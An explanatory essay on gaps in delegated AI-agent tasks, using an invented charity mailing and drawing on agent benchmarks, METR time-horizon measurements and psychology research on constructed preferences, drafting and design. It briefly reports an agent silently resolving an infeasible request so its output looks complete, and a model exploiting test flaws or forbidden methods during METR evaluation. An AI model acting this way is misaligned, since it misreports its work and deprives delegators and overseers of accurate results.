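# Ambiguity that surfaces only during execution of a delegated AI task

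## What kinds of gap appear only once delegated work is under way?

Delegating a task means handing it to someone else along with the smaller decisions that come up in doing it. People now delegate work to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task by taking many actions of their own, such as searching, editing files or running code. The delegator is the person who gives the task and whose wishes decide whether the result is right. The up-front specification is everything the delegator states about the task before the agent starts. No specification covers every choice, and a gap is a choice it leaves open that affects whether the result is right. Some gaps are obvious to anyone who reads the request carefully, but others appear only when the agent is partway through the work or when the delegator looks at what it has produced.

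An invented example shows how these kinds of gap differ. The director of a small charity asks an agent to merge two lists of donors, one from fundraising events and one from online giving, and to write each donor a thank-you letter to go out by post. She attaches the files and turns to other work. The request looks clear, but she did not say who signs the letters. In the merged list, 140 pairs of records share an address but not a surname, and each pair could need one letter or two. She does not know whether the letters should mention the amount of the gift. Some of the donors have also opted out of post.

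### Four kinds of gap

The missing signatory is a withheld detail, meaning one the delegator could have given at the start but did not. The director knows who signs letters to donors but did not think to write it down, perhaps because the answer is so familiar to her. The agent could ask before it opens either file, and a form with a line for the signatory would have made the question unnecessary.

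Nobody could have settled the question of the 140 pairs in this way, because nobody knew they existed. They present a discovered choice, a gap created by a fact that the work turns up. The director might well have a view as soon as she heard about the pairs, but nobody can tell her until the agent has matched the two lists by address. Even then, the records don't show whether a pair is a married couple with different names, two tenants who have never spoken, or one woman who gave first under her maiden name and later under her married one. A joint letter would suit the couple but would reveal to each tenant that the other had given. An experienced fundraiser might have seen some of this coming and written a rule about households, though it would have covered only the oddities she had met before. The line between a discovered choice and a withheld detail therefore depends partly on who is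 delegating.

Whether to state the amount of the gift is a different sort of problem, since all the facts are available from the start but the director has no opinion yet. A figure in the letter might strike her as warm or as something closer to a receipt, and she cannot tell which until she reads a letter that thanks a particular person for a gift of £25. This is an unformed preference, a gap that the delegator cannot fill when the agent asks, because she has no view until she sees an option, a draft or an explanation. (Psychologists speak of a constructed preference when people form a preference in the act of choosing or judging, rather than recalling one they already had.) The question is worth asking only once there is a draft. Asking earlier can even do harm, because the director may answer anyway, to be helpful or to get on with her day, and the agent will then apply a guess to the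 whole mailing as if it were an instruction.

An infeasible request is a stated wish that the work shows to be impossible, so that someone must choose a fallback. The director clearly asked for thanks to go by post, but some donors have opted out of post. Had she known, she could have chosen a fallback for them at the start, such as an email, a telephone call, or no thanks at all. A colleague who looks after the mailing preferences may have known about the opt-outs all along. The agent will discover the problem only if it reaches the opt-out column and connects it with the instruction about post. It may then resolve the conflict without mentioning it, either by dropping these donors, who then get no thanks, or by writing to them anyway, and in both cases the finished pile of letters looks complete.

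These categories describe why an answer is missing, and the same choice can move from one category to another during a job. If the director names the chair of trustees as signatory and the agent then finds that the chair resigned last month, what began as a withheld detail is now an infeasible request.

A more careful brief or questions at the outset can fill only the gaps left by withheld details. The director could write ten pages and answer questions for an hour, and the 140 pairs would still be undiscovered in the files. General instructions help a little. "Use your judgement" leaves the decision to the agent, and "email anyone you cannot write to" works only if she has guessed the obstacle correctly.

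*ACCORD* (2026), a test of shopping and travel agents, sorts wishes in a similar way. In its opening example, a person asks an agent to book a flight to New York. The traveller has forgotten to give dates, which is a withheld detail, and has a budget too low for any available flight, which makes the request infeasible. The traveller also doesn't realise they need checked luggage until the agent mentions a fare that includes it. *ACCORD* calls this last kind of wish a triggered preference and holds that an agent cannot obtain it by asking directly, but must first show the user the relevant information. A triggered preference loosely resembles an unformed one. In another *ACCORD* example, though, a shopper has never heard of carbon-fibre plates in running shoes, and so lacks a fact as well as a view, whereas the charity director knows what a gift amount is.

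The taxonomies differ in two other ways. *ACCORD* has a category for wishes that the user would give up, though they would be less satisfied. This category is based on how much a wish matters, while the four kinds of gap are based on when anyone can state it, so a flexible wish can fall under any of the four. *ACCORD* also has no real counterpart to the discovered choice, in which a fact buried in the materials means the delegator has to decide something they had no particular wish about.

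### How an agent works through a long task

An agent combines a language model with software, often called a scaffold, that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop. The model receives the instruction and chooses an action, such as opening a file, and the software carries it out and returns the result. The model then uses the result and the record of its earlier steps to choose the next action, until the task is finished or the run reaches a limit on time or the amount of text. In the donor job, the agent might open both files, write a short program to match names, look at the records that failed to match, correct the program, produce the merged list, draft a letter and generate the rest from the draft. *ACCORD* usefully models every step as a choice between acting on the environment and sending the user a message, so the agent can ask the director a question at any point. When it meets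 a gap, it can ask, make a choice and report it, or make a choice and carry on without reporting it.

Guessing instead of asking becomes riskier as runs grow longer. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that work from incomplete instructions, defines a long-horizon workflow as one of dozens to hundreds of sequential actions in which the agent can contact a person, but doing so has drawbacks. The paper lists these as interrupting the person, delaying the work until they reply, and losing their trust if the agent asks too much. These drawbacks push agents towards guessing, and the chance of at least one wrong guess grows with each choice. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent guesses right nine times in ten and that its choices are independent. It will get all of ten choices right only about 35% of the time.

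In a longer task, each wrong guess also takes more work to undo. How much more depends on commitment, the share of the work already done that depends on the unsettled choice. If the agent notices the 140 pairs while it is still merging the lists, it can take either view of them and change course with little rework. Once it has written separate letters to everyone concerned, 280 letters depend on that decision, as does any count of donors or postage it has drawn up from them. The director may not know that the agent made a choice that could be reversed.

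The best-known measure of how long a task AI agents can complete is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, has the agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's May 2026 entry for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, or two working days. The figure is a lower bound because METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was then using. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, gave about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, then among the strongest models, on an earlier and smaller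 set of tasks.

Measurement has since become harder. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model exploited flaws in the test or used forbidden methods. METR published further measurements in November, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, for instance, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

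A 16-hour horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person, not how long the agent runs. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A delegator could therefore hand over two days' work in the morning and find it finished that afternoon, with every gap already filled by guesswork.

METR's tasks also leave less room for gaps than the charity director's job, because METR designs them to be self-contained and well-specified, with success criteria that software can check. METR acknowledges that most real work draws on earlier conversations and tacit knowledge. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it similarly defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take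 a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still judge which ideas and results to pursue.

AI time horizons are much shorter in day-to-day work than on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam compares horizons at 80% reliability, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. He gives about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks, against about nine minutes for AI models on real tasks inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. The comparison does not show that gaps appearing during the work cause this difference, because Naam has already adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faulty tools. Part of the remaining difference arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert in the field may be up to ten times quicker.

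### Careless instructions and unanswerable questions

Many of the gaps in delegated work may be ones that neither the delegator nor the agent can settle at the outset. People surely also write careless instructions, and under either explanation we would expect agents to keep running into missing information. To separate the two, imagine that the charity director writes down everything she knows and wants, and answers every question the agent can think of before it opens the files. If carelessness were the whole problem, her letters would now come out right. If many gaps can't be settled in advance, she has settled the signatory but still has to deal with the 140 pairs, the gift amounts and the donors who refuse post. Better forms and a round of opening questions would fix carelessness, but gaps that can't be settled in advance require some way of bringing choices back to the delegator during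 the work.

Much of the available evidence on agents bears only on the weaker claim. Pu and colleagues deleted details from complete task descriptions. On one set of tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 could do from the full text, its success rate fell to 60.5% with one detail missing and 38.7% with two. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. But every deleted detail was in the original description, so an early question could have filled each gap. *ACCORD* comes nearer to the stronger claim because it includes wishes that surface only during the work. In its shopping scenarios, 7.2% of the wishes are triggered and 20.2% are unachievable; in its travel scenarios, the figures are 15.6% and 20.3%. Those proportions are design choices, so they don't show how often such wishes arise when real people delegate real work.

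The stronger claim would be much less convincing if a quick survey of the materials turned up nearly every discovered choice and infeasible request. The charity's agent could have found both the 140 pairs and the opt-outs by reading two spreadsheets before it wrote any letters, and could then have asked the director both questions at once. In other tasks, the agent can't find the problem until it has finished some of the work. And even after a survey of the files, the director would have no view on whether to mention the gift, because she needs to see a draft to form one.

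## Do people know what they want before they see the options?

Since the late 1960s, psychologists have gathered evidence that people often have no complete ranking of their options, and that the form of a question helps determine the answer. Standard economic theories of choice assume instead that a person can rank any set of options and takes whichever ranks highest. If that were so, a well-aimed question would get the director's view on the gift amount at any time, like looking up a record in the charity's spreadsheets. Much of the evidence against this assumption began with a puzzle about gambling.

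### Two bets and two questions

In the first experiment of *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971), 173 male undergraduates saw pairs of bets and picked the one they would rather play from each pair, with no money at stake. In one pair, the safe bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs are almost identical, at $3.95 and $3.94. After about an hour of other work, the students saw the bets again, one at a time, and named the lowest price at which they would sell an imaginary ticket to play each one.

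Of 173 students who judged six pairs of bets, 127 asked a higher price for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen to play the safe bet. If a single underlying value produced both answers, they would have asked more for the bet they preferred to play. The opposite inconsistency, choosing the long shot and then pricing the safe bet higher, was rare, and 144 students never showed it.

| | Priced the safe bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
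|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

The students also rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4. Those who chose the safe bet felt about as strongly when they went on to contradict themselves (an average of 3.10) as when they did not (3.06), which suggests that they didn't contradict themselves because they were indifferent between the bets.

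Careless mistakes don't explain the pattern either, and a little algebra shows why. Suppose that the safe bet is truly the preferred one in a proportion *p* of cases, whichever way the experimenter asks, and that random slips sometimes flip a choice or a price. Call the top row of the table *a* and *b* and the bottom row *c* and *d*. The error rates then cancel out, leaving

*p*(1 − *p*) = (*ad* − *bc*) / ((*a* + *d*) − (*b* + *c*)).

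With the figures in the table, the right-hand side is about 0.29. No proportion can satisfy this, because *p*(1 − *p*) never exceeds 0.25. The same thing happens in the other two experiments in the paper.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price bets and choose between them in different ways. Someone naming a price starts from the amount they could win and adjusts it downwards for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point and can compare them feature by feature. The second experiment supports this account. Across 49 pairs, the relative size of the two prizes correlated with which bet students priced higher (0.55) but not with which they chose. The difference between the possible losses correlated with their choices (0.82) but had no effect on their prices. Reversals were less common in this experiment,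 where students named buying prices, which tend to be lower than selling prices. Students who had chosen the safe bet priced the long shot higher about half the time, compared with more than 80% in the first experiment.

In the third experiment the experimenters tried to make consistent answers as likely as possible. They gave 14 students long individual instructions, played the bets for real money on a roulette wheel, and had each student make every choice and name every price three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the last round. Six students still put a higher price on the other bet in every pair where they had chosen the safe one, and five did so in some pairs. The experimenters then tried to persuade eleven of the students to change their answers. Six did so after a little persuasion, and three only after being shown how their pattern of answers could cost them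 money. Two refused to change anything.

Lichtenstein and Slovic excerpted a half-hour interview with a student who chose a bet with 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points over one with 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600, but priced them at 400 and 550 points. Lichtenstein took him through a "money pump", a series of trades that his own answers committed him to accept and that left him poorer. He would pay her 550 points for the long shot, swap it for the safe bet he preferred, and sell that back to her for 401, ending 149 points down and with no bet. He understood the problem immediately but couldn't decide which answer to change. He told her that he would not be happier playing the long shot, and that he would be pricing it below 400 "just to make myself look rational". He conceded only that he might change something if he had a lot more time.

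### From the laboratory to the casino

Students playing for small sums may have little reason to think hard, so Lichtenstein and Slovic moved the experiment to the balcony of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972) is the full report behind their 1973 journal article. A professional dealer ran the game, and players bought the chips with their own money. Forty-four people, including seven who worked as dealers in the city, completed at least one game. They chose the safe bet 229 times and then priced the long shot higher in 185 of those cases, or 81%. The stakes were still modest, since nobody chose chips worth more than 25 cents, though one player lost $82.75.

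The casino version also included bets that the player should expect to lose. Lichtenstein and Slovic predicted the opposite reversal for these, because a person pricing a bad bet should start from the amount they could lose and so judge the long shot, with its large possible loss, more harshly than when choosing. Players chose the long shot in 112 of these pairs, and in 85 of those (76%) they gave the safe bet the better price. The analysis leaves out about a third of the pairs of losing bets, in which the player's two prices had opposite signs. Even so, the result weakens a rival explanation of the earlier findings, that people ask high prices because they want to keep the bets and play them, since that motive would have made a reversal on the losing bets less likely.

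In his 1995 review *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic recounts how the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit this finding as it applied to economics. They listed thirteen objections and possible flaws, strengthened the incentives, let people say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions in case psychologists were making the participants behave oddly. To their surprise, the reversals persisted.

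### Procedure invariance

The result was awkward for economists because it violates procedure invariance, the principle that equivalent methods of finding out a person's preferences should produce the same order. Weighing has this property. A pan balance shows directly which of two stones is heavier, a sliding scale gives the weight of each stone separately, and the two methods agree on the order. Choosing between two options is like using the pan balance, and pricing each one is like using the sliding scale.

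Let H be the safe bet, L the long shot, and C(H) and C(L) the prices a person puts on them. In a reversal, the person prefers H to L but sets C(L) above C(H). If the prices are accurate, the person is indifferent between each bet and its price. So C(H) is as good as H, which is better than L, which is as good as C(L), which is more money than C(H). The person therefore seems to prefer C(H) to itself. Either their preferences are circular, or pricing and choosing do not measure the same thing and procedure invariance fails.

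Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, tested whether reversals come from circular preferences or from the way people price the bets. They asked each person to choose between each bet and a sum of cash that fell between the person's two prices. People with circular preferences will take the long shot over the cash and the cash over the safe bet. People who have overpriced the long shot will take the cash over it, even though they priced the long shot higher. According to Slovic's review, only 10% of the reversals were circular. The other 90% violated procedure invariance, meaning that the order of preference depended on how people were asked, and overpricing of the long shot accounted for nearly two-thirds of all the patterns. Slovic warns against concluding that choices show the true preference and prices a distorted one, since labels like "overpricing"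 mean only that the two methods disagree.

People's choices and the prices they set also conflict outside gambling. Tversky and colleagues asked people about a payment of $1,600 in a year and a half and one of $2,500 in five years. When choosing between them, 74% took the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher cash value on the later one. Slovic also describes an experiment in which people chose between cleaner air and a better computer and then priced each, and 41% chose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer. Reversals are less frequent when the prizes are things like cinema passes and dinners instead of money, falling in one comparison from 41% to 24%. We would expect this if a question about money makes people attend to money.

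### What the reversals suggest about values

Tversky and Thaler (1990), in *Anomalies*, set out three ways to read the findings. Values might exist the way body temperature does, so that people report them as well as they can, perhaps with some bias. People might instead know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. Or they might construct their preferences when asked for them, which Tversky and Thaler thought best fitted the evidence. Slovic likewise argues that people build their preferences on the spot, using whatever methods suit the task, rather than reading them off a "master list". They may start from a convenient number and adjust it, rely on the most important feature, or ignore differences that seem minor. He applies this to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments.

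The students in the betting experiments knew every probability and payoff, so missing facts can't explain why their answers changed with the question. But the experimenters picked pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs, where a small influence is enough to change the order. The results are therefore most informative about close choices in which one good thing has to be traded against another. The charity director's decision about whether to mention £25 is quite possibly a choice of this kind, unlike the decision about whether to thank donors at all.

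An irrelevant number can also influence how much people say they would pay for something. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then gave the most they would pay. Some of the purchases were real. Students whose digits fell in the top fifth offered an average of about $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered about $16. Yet nearly everyone valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. The title refers to this combination of sensible relative values and an arbitrary overall level.

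The size of this anchoring effect is in doubt. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated another experiment from the same paper, in which people named the payment they would want for listening to an unpleasant noise, and found a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Still, the possibility of anchoring is a reason for an agent to word its questions carefully. If the agent asks whether to state the amount for gifts above £100, it suggests a threshold to a director who had none in mind.

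### Preferences that fade and preferences that settle

In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) studied how long preferences last when people form them while deciding. They asked students to rate features of a job, such as a private office or a long commute, before showing them any job offers. The students then chose between two imaginary offers, each with advantages and disadvantages, and rated the same features again. Their ratings had moved in favour of the job they were choosing. Its good points seemed better and its bad points less bad, while the ratings for the other job moved the opposite way.

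This shift mostly wore off. The second experiment gave 82 students two choices. In one of them, the average lean towards the chosen job, on a scale from −5 to +5, rose from 0.84 before the decision to 1.56 at the time of it, then fell to 1.01 about ten minutes later. Three of the four groups of choosers in that experiment were back near their starting point within 15 minutes, but the group that took a higher salary along with a longer commute and a cubicle was not. In the first experiment, with 28 students, ratings of how desirable each feature was had returned to their original level a week later. Ratings of how much each feature mattered recovered less. Features on which the chosen job was worse had dropped in importance from 5.7 to 4.57 on a scale from 0 to 8, and after a week they had risen only to 4.75.

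Simon and colleagues qualify this finding. The students' choices agreed with the preferences they had stated at the start, so deciding had exaggerated an existing leaning without reversing it. The jobs were also hypothetical. The researchers expect longer-lasting changes when the features are new to the person, or when the person keeps returning to the decision afterwards, as when a driver regrets her car every time she fills it with petrol.

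Experience with a kind of choice can make preferences steadier. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) used irritating noises because they wanted a subject on which nobody would have prior opinions. Participants could earn points towards their pay by listening to sounds that varied in loudness and length. Before the main task, one group read descriptions of the sounds, another also heard them, a third made easy choices in which one option was plainly worse, and the fourth made hard choices with real trade-offs. All 84 students then made the same 45 choices and finally divided 100 points among the ten sounds to show which they preferred. The researchers counted how often a choice contradicted these final scores.

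The first three groups became steadily more consistent over the 45 choices. The group that had begun with hard choices did not, which Hoeffler and Ariely take as a sign that its members had already worked out their preferences. This is suggestive at best, because the groups did not differ significantly in their total number of contradictions. Confidence differed more clearly, with people who had practised on easy choices feeling surer than those who had practised on hard ones, apparently because the easy choices had made it seem that there was little to weigh up.

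In a later experiment, 39 students each made 12 choices from sets of three microwave ovens and rated all the ovens at the end. They chose faster as they went along, and the share of choices that contradicted their final ratings fell from 60% in the first half to 49% in the second. Picking at random would contradict the ratings about 67% of the time, so the early choices were hardly better than guesses. A single session can start to steady a preference, but even the later choices here were far from settled. Hoeffler and Ariely distinguish this settling from acquiring a taste, as when people who begin with sweet, light beer come to like bitter beer. In that case a person's standards change, much as they do in criteria drift, when judging actual outputs changes what someone is looking for.

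Fischhoff (1991), in *Value Elicitation*, argued that people are most likely to have articulated values, meaning ones they can state on request, about matters that are familiar and important to them, that they have heard others discuss, and whose consequences are few, easy to compare and already part of their experience. Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, argued that people construct preferences while choosing because they can process only so much information and bring several goals to a choice. This is more likely when a decision is complex or unfamiliar, whereas someone who has bought the same coffee for years can recall what they like.

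### Are preferences discovered instead?

Plott, whose attempt with Grether to remove the reversals had failed, later disputed that people make up preferences as they go. His discovered preference hypothesis (1996) holds that people have consistent preferences but must find out what they are through practice, incentives and feedback. Their early answers to an unfamiliar question would then reflect those preferences poorly. Slovic's review includes some evidence for this view. Chu and Chu (1990) and Cox and Grether (1994) eliminated preference reversals by using markets with repeated trading, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

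Those results don't show whether participants had found out which bet they preferred or had just learned to give answers that did not cost them money. The student in Lichtenstein's interview knew that lowering a price would make his answers consistent, but he objected that the lower price would be wrong. If a market had penalised him until he lowered it anyway, his answers would have been consistent but not necessarily closer to what he wanted.

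Simonson (2008), in *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?*, made a different case against the constructive view. He thought researchers had focused so much on the effects of wording and context that they neglected inherent preferences, fairly stable dispositions that may lie dormant until a person encounters something that activates them. Someone with no opinion about pillow firmness may still reliably sleep better on one pillow than another. Enthusiasm for an entirely new kind of product is also hard to explain by how a shop presented it.

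If preferences are discovered or inherent, a person who sees the options in a different order, or answers a different kind of question about them, should end up with much the same view once they have enough experience. If people construct their preferences, the order or the question may have a lasting effect. The evidence is mixed. Market experience can make preference reversals disappear, and most of the shifts that Simon and colleagues measured soon wore off, but careful thought and reminders did not make Lichtenstein and Slovic's students consistent. Each account is probably true of some preferences. Hoeffler and Ariely take roughly this position, arguing that people construct preferences when they are new to a kind of choice and rely on more stable ones as they gain experience.

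### What an early question can obtain

None of these experiments involved delegating a task, so applying them to a brief for an AI agent means extrapolating from bets, noises and job offers. Still, on every account, asking the charity director whether a letter should mention the gift is premature until she has a letter to read. If she has an inherent preference, she can't report it until a letter brings it out. If she has a consistent preference to discover, she needs practice and feedback to find it. If she will construct her preference, it doesn't exist yet. The accounts differ on what seeing the letter does, and so on whether a preference that the agent has helped to shape deserves the same deference as one she already held.

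The director may well answer even if the question comes too early. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students named a price for bet after bet without complaint, but those prices contradicted their choices. How sure she sounds is a poor guide to whether she knows what she wants, because Hoeffler and Ariely's most confident participants were those who had practised on easy choices.

Familiar, repeated choices are the exception. A director who has sent this mailing every December for ten years, has tried it with and without the amount, and remembers the complaints can answer as soon as anyone asks. She has only left out a detail, whereas a newcomer might not have formed a preference yet. An agent can sometimes tell which is the case from the files. A folder of past letters that always mention the amount would be good evidence of a settled practice, but weaker evidence of a settled preference, because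 she may have copied the first year's letter ever since without comparing it with an alternative.

For a director who is new to the choice, the form of the question matters as well as its timing. To answer "Should the letters state the amount?", she has to judge one feature by itself. One of the students in the 1971 study said his view of the long shot changed when he priced it because "it wasn't being compared with something". The director could instead compare two versions of the same letter, one with the amount and one without. The research does not establish that this would reveal her true preference, since choosing is only one of several ways to elicit a preference. But the charity needs her to judge letters that donors will read, and reading two letters is closer to that than answering an abstract question about them.

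The pair of letters should also show her the real trade-off. A thank-you for £25 and another for £5,000 would show her that the same sentence can seem fussy in one case and properly respectful in the other. If one letter had an obvious mistake, she would choose easily and confidently but learn little about what she wanted. Once she has chosen, the agent has good reason to apply her choice to this mailing, but less reason to treat her explanation as a rule for the next one. If she says that warmth matters far more to her than keeping records, the choice she just made may have influenced that view, and she may see it differently by the spring appeal.

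## What do drafts and prototypes reveal that a brief cannot?

When the agent drafts a letter to a donor who gave £25, it has to choose a greeting, a first sentence, a length and a tone, as well as whether to mention the gift. The director's request didn't cover the greeting, first sentence, length or tone. She reads "Dear Margaret" and knows at once that it is wrong, because Margaret Hughes is 84 and signs her letters "Mrs M. Hughes". She asks the agent to use surnames for donors who sign this way. The next draft begins "Dear Mrs Hughes", and now the breezy second paragraph, which she had passed over the first time, looks out of place.

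Whoever drafts a letter has to fill every gap in the brief, including gaps nobody had noticed, such as how to greet the recipient. The delegator can then react to the result, and she often senses that something is wrong before she can say what. Once she puts the objection into words, it becomes a requirement. The agent applies it, and the new version exposes another choice. Researchers have described this cycle in writing, design and software, usually while arguing against the older view that people first decide what they want and then carry it out.

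A draft can bring out knowledge the delegator already had. Breaux and Singhal (2026), in *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*, call this tacit knowledge, or "unknown knowns", which people fail to pass on because they don't realise they have it or struggle to express it. Software teams usually try to elicit it through interviews. Breaux and Singhal expect language models to do poorly at this, since unstated needs are unlikely to appear in the models' training text. The director could have told the agent about Mrs Hughes, so the greeting counts as a withheld detail. But a general question about the letters might well not have reminded the director of her, whereas the wrong greeting did so immediately.

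### Writers who change their goals

John Hayes and Linda Flower studied writing by asking people to think aloud as they composed and analysing the transcripts. The abstract of Hayes and Flower (1980), *Writing as Problem Solving*, lists five features of the process, the last being that writers may change their goals as a result of writing. Their model then included only the other four. In *A Cognitive Process Theory of Writing* (1981), they made this feature a central claim, arguing that writers start with a purpose, break it into smaller ones, and sometimes replace even the main purpose because of what they have learned by writing.

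In *Revision Strategies of Student Writers and Experienced Adult Writers* (1980), Nancy Sommers, who taught composition, compared how 20 first-year university students and 20 journalists, editors and academics revised their writing. Each person wrote three essays and rewrote each one twice. Sommers sorted every change by type (deleting, substituting, adding or reordering) and by size, from a single word to a whole theme, and interviewed the writers about their revisions.

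The students mostly swapped words. They assumed their meaning was complete and needed only better wording, and if an essay had come easily they saw no reason to revise it. They noticed repeated words but not repeated ideas. When Sommers asked why they had stopped, they typically replied that they knew "something larger was wrong" but didn't think moving words around would help. They changed ideas only in their opening paragraphs, where several tried two or three versions. Because they had settled on a thesis statement before finding out what they wanted to say, they had little room to change direction.

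The experienced writers used all four types of change at every level, though they mostly changed sentences. They described a first draft as a scattered attempt to mark out the territory, and said they began to see the shape of an argument in the second. Sommers thought they revised because they sensed a mismatch between what they intended and what they had written, and that they worked out their meaning by resolving it.

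This comparison doesn't show that revising this way made them good writers, because journalists and first-year students differ in many other respects. But it suggests that people vary in how much they can learn from the same draft. A director who reads as Sommers's students did will correct the adjectives in the agent's letter and approve it even if its whole approach is wrong.

### Where the new ideas come from

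Galbraith and Baaijen (2018) argue in *The Work of Writing* that much of what a writer says was never in memory as a finished idea. David Galbraith, a psychologist who studies writing, thinks the usual explanation of discovery in writing leaves this out. In that explanation, writers retrieve ideas from memory and then reshape them to suit a reader. Beginners mostly put ideas down in the order they occur, while experts select and reorganise them and so understand the subject better by the end.

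Galbraith and Baaijen base their explanation on a type of artificial neural network that stores knowledge in the strengths of the connections between many simple units. Given "canary" and "can", one such network produces "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing", though no single unit in it stands for a canary. Galbraith and Baaijen suggest that a topic similarly activates a writer's whole understanding at once, and that the first sentence captures only part of what was activated. Expressing that part reduces its activation, so when the writer returns to the topic, a different pattern emerges and the next sentence expresses some of the remainder. On this account, writers discover ideas because their knowledge had never taken that form before. The network shows only that knowledge could be stored this way, so evidence for the theory has to come from experiments with writers.

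*Discovery Through Writing* (Baaijen and Galbraith, 2018) summarises several of those experiments, which used a questionnaire on self-monitoring, or how far people adjust their behaviour to an audience. High scorers produced more new ideas when making notes for an essay than when writing full text, and more when they had organised an outline first. Low scorers produced more new ideas when writing full text, and did better when they had settled only the overall goal beforehand. Both groups changed their understanding of the topic by similar amounts, which suggests more than one route to discovery.

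Baaijen and Galbraith then recorded the keystrokes of high and low scorers as they wrote under two planning conditions. Producing sentences spontaneously and revising the text as a whole were both related to discovery, but they had opposite relationships with text quality. This is hard to reconcile with the older explanation, which expects the same skilled problem-solving to improve both prose and understanding. It also means that a good text is weak evidence that its writer learned much from writing it. Planning is still useful, and earlier research consistently found that outlining beforehand is associated with higher-quality texts.

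### Designers who change the problem

In design, an attempted solution can change the problem. Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber made this argument about public policy in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They called problems such as poverty "wicked", partly because nobody can state them completely in advance. A planner who tries to describe poverty has to say whether it means low income and, if so, whether the cause is the economy or people's skills. Each answer suggests a remedy. The information she needs therefore depends on the solutions she has in mind, and a complete description would require her to think of every possible solution beforehand.

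Rittel and Webber did not conclude that planners should work by trial and error, because a city cannot easily correct a motorway after building it to see how it works, and every attempt affects people's lives. People can learn this way only when they can discard what they tried. The director can discard a letter while it is still on her screen, but not after it has reached Mrs Hughes.

Donald Schön's *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983) analyses a session in an architecture studio in which a student called Petra discusses her drawings for a school with her teacher. Petra had drawn six classrooms, found them too small in scale to do much with, and rearranged them into L shapes. The new layout put neighbouring year groups together, which she said was closer to what she had wanted educationally "anyway". Schön called this kind of thinking reflection-in-action. A designer makes a move, notices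 consequences she had not intended, and sees the problem differently because of them.

Petra may have always wanted neighbouring year groups together, as her "anyway" suggests, and the L shapes reminded her. Or she may have started to want it when she saw it on paper, and then felt as though she always had. We can't tell which from a transcript, and the same uncertainty underlies the dispute over whether people discover or construct their preferences.

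Kees Dorst and Nigel Cross looked for the process under more controlled conditions. For *Creativity in the Design Process* (2001), nine experienced industrial designers thought aloud while working separately on the same brief, a system for dealing with litter on Dutch trains. Dorst and Cross compared the transcripts with an existing model of co-evolution, in which problem and solution develop together. The designers began by exploring the problem until they found a part of it that they could structure. That part suggested the beginnings of a solution, and working on the solution changed their understanding of the problem. They went back and forth until problem and solution fitted.

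Many of the designers learned how much of the litter consisted of newspapers and redefined the task as dealing with newspapers separately from other rubbish. Several thought this insight was original, although colleagues working alone on the same brief had reached it too. A fact they discovered during the work had become a new requirement, much as the 140 pairs of donors do for the charity. Dorst and Cross took the transcripts as general support for the model. However, they had no comparison group of designers who kept to the original problem, so the study shows how experienced designers work but not whether their way produces better bins.

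### Building software twice

Winston Royce's *Managing the Development of Large Software Systems* (1970) is famous for its diagram of a project moving through requirements, analysis, design, coding and testing, a sequence that others later named the waterfall. Royce accepted the basic sequence but considered it risky to run through it only once, because builders would not experience until the final testing stage what they had previously only analysed. Breaux and Singhal retell this as a point about requirements, but Royce's own examples were timing, storage and data transfer, which concern how a program behaves on a machine rather than what a customer wants.

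Royce recommended that when a program is the first of its kind, the customer should receive the second version. A 30-month project might spend ten months on a pilot. He also wanted formal reviews with the customer before delivery, because people interpret a software design differently even after agreeing on it. He still favored detailed specifications, and thought a $5 million program might need about 1,500 pages of them, compared with 30 for hardware at the same price.

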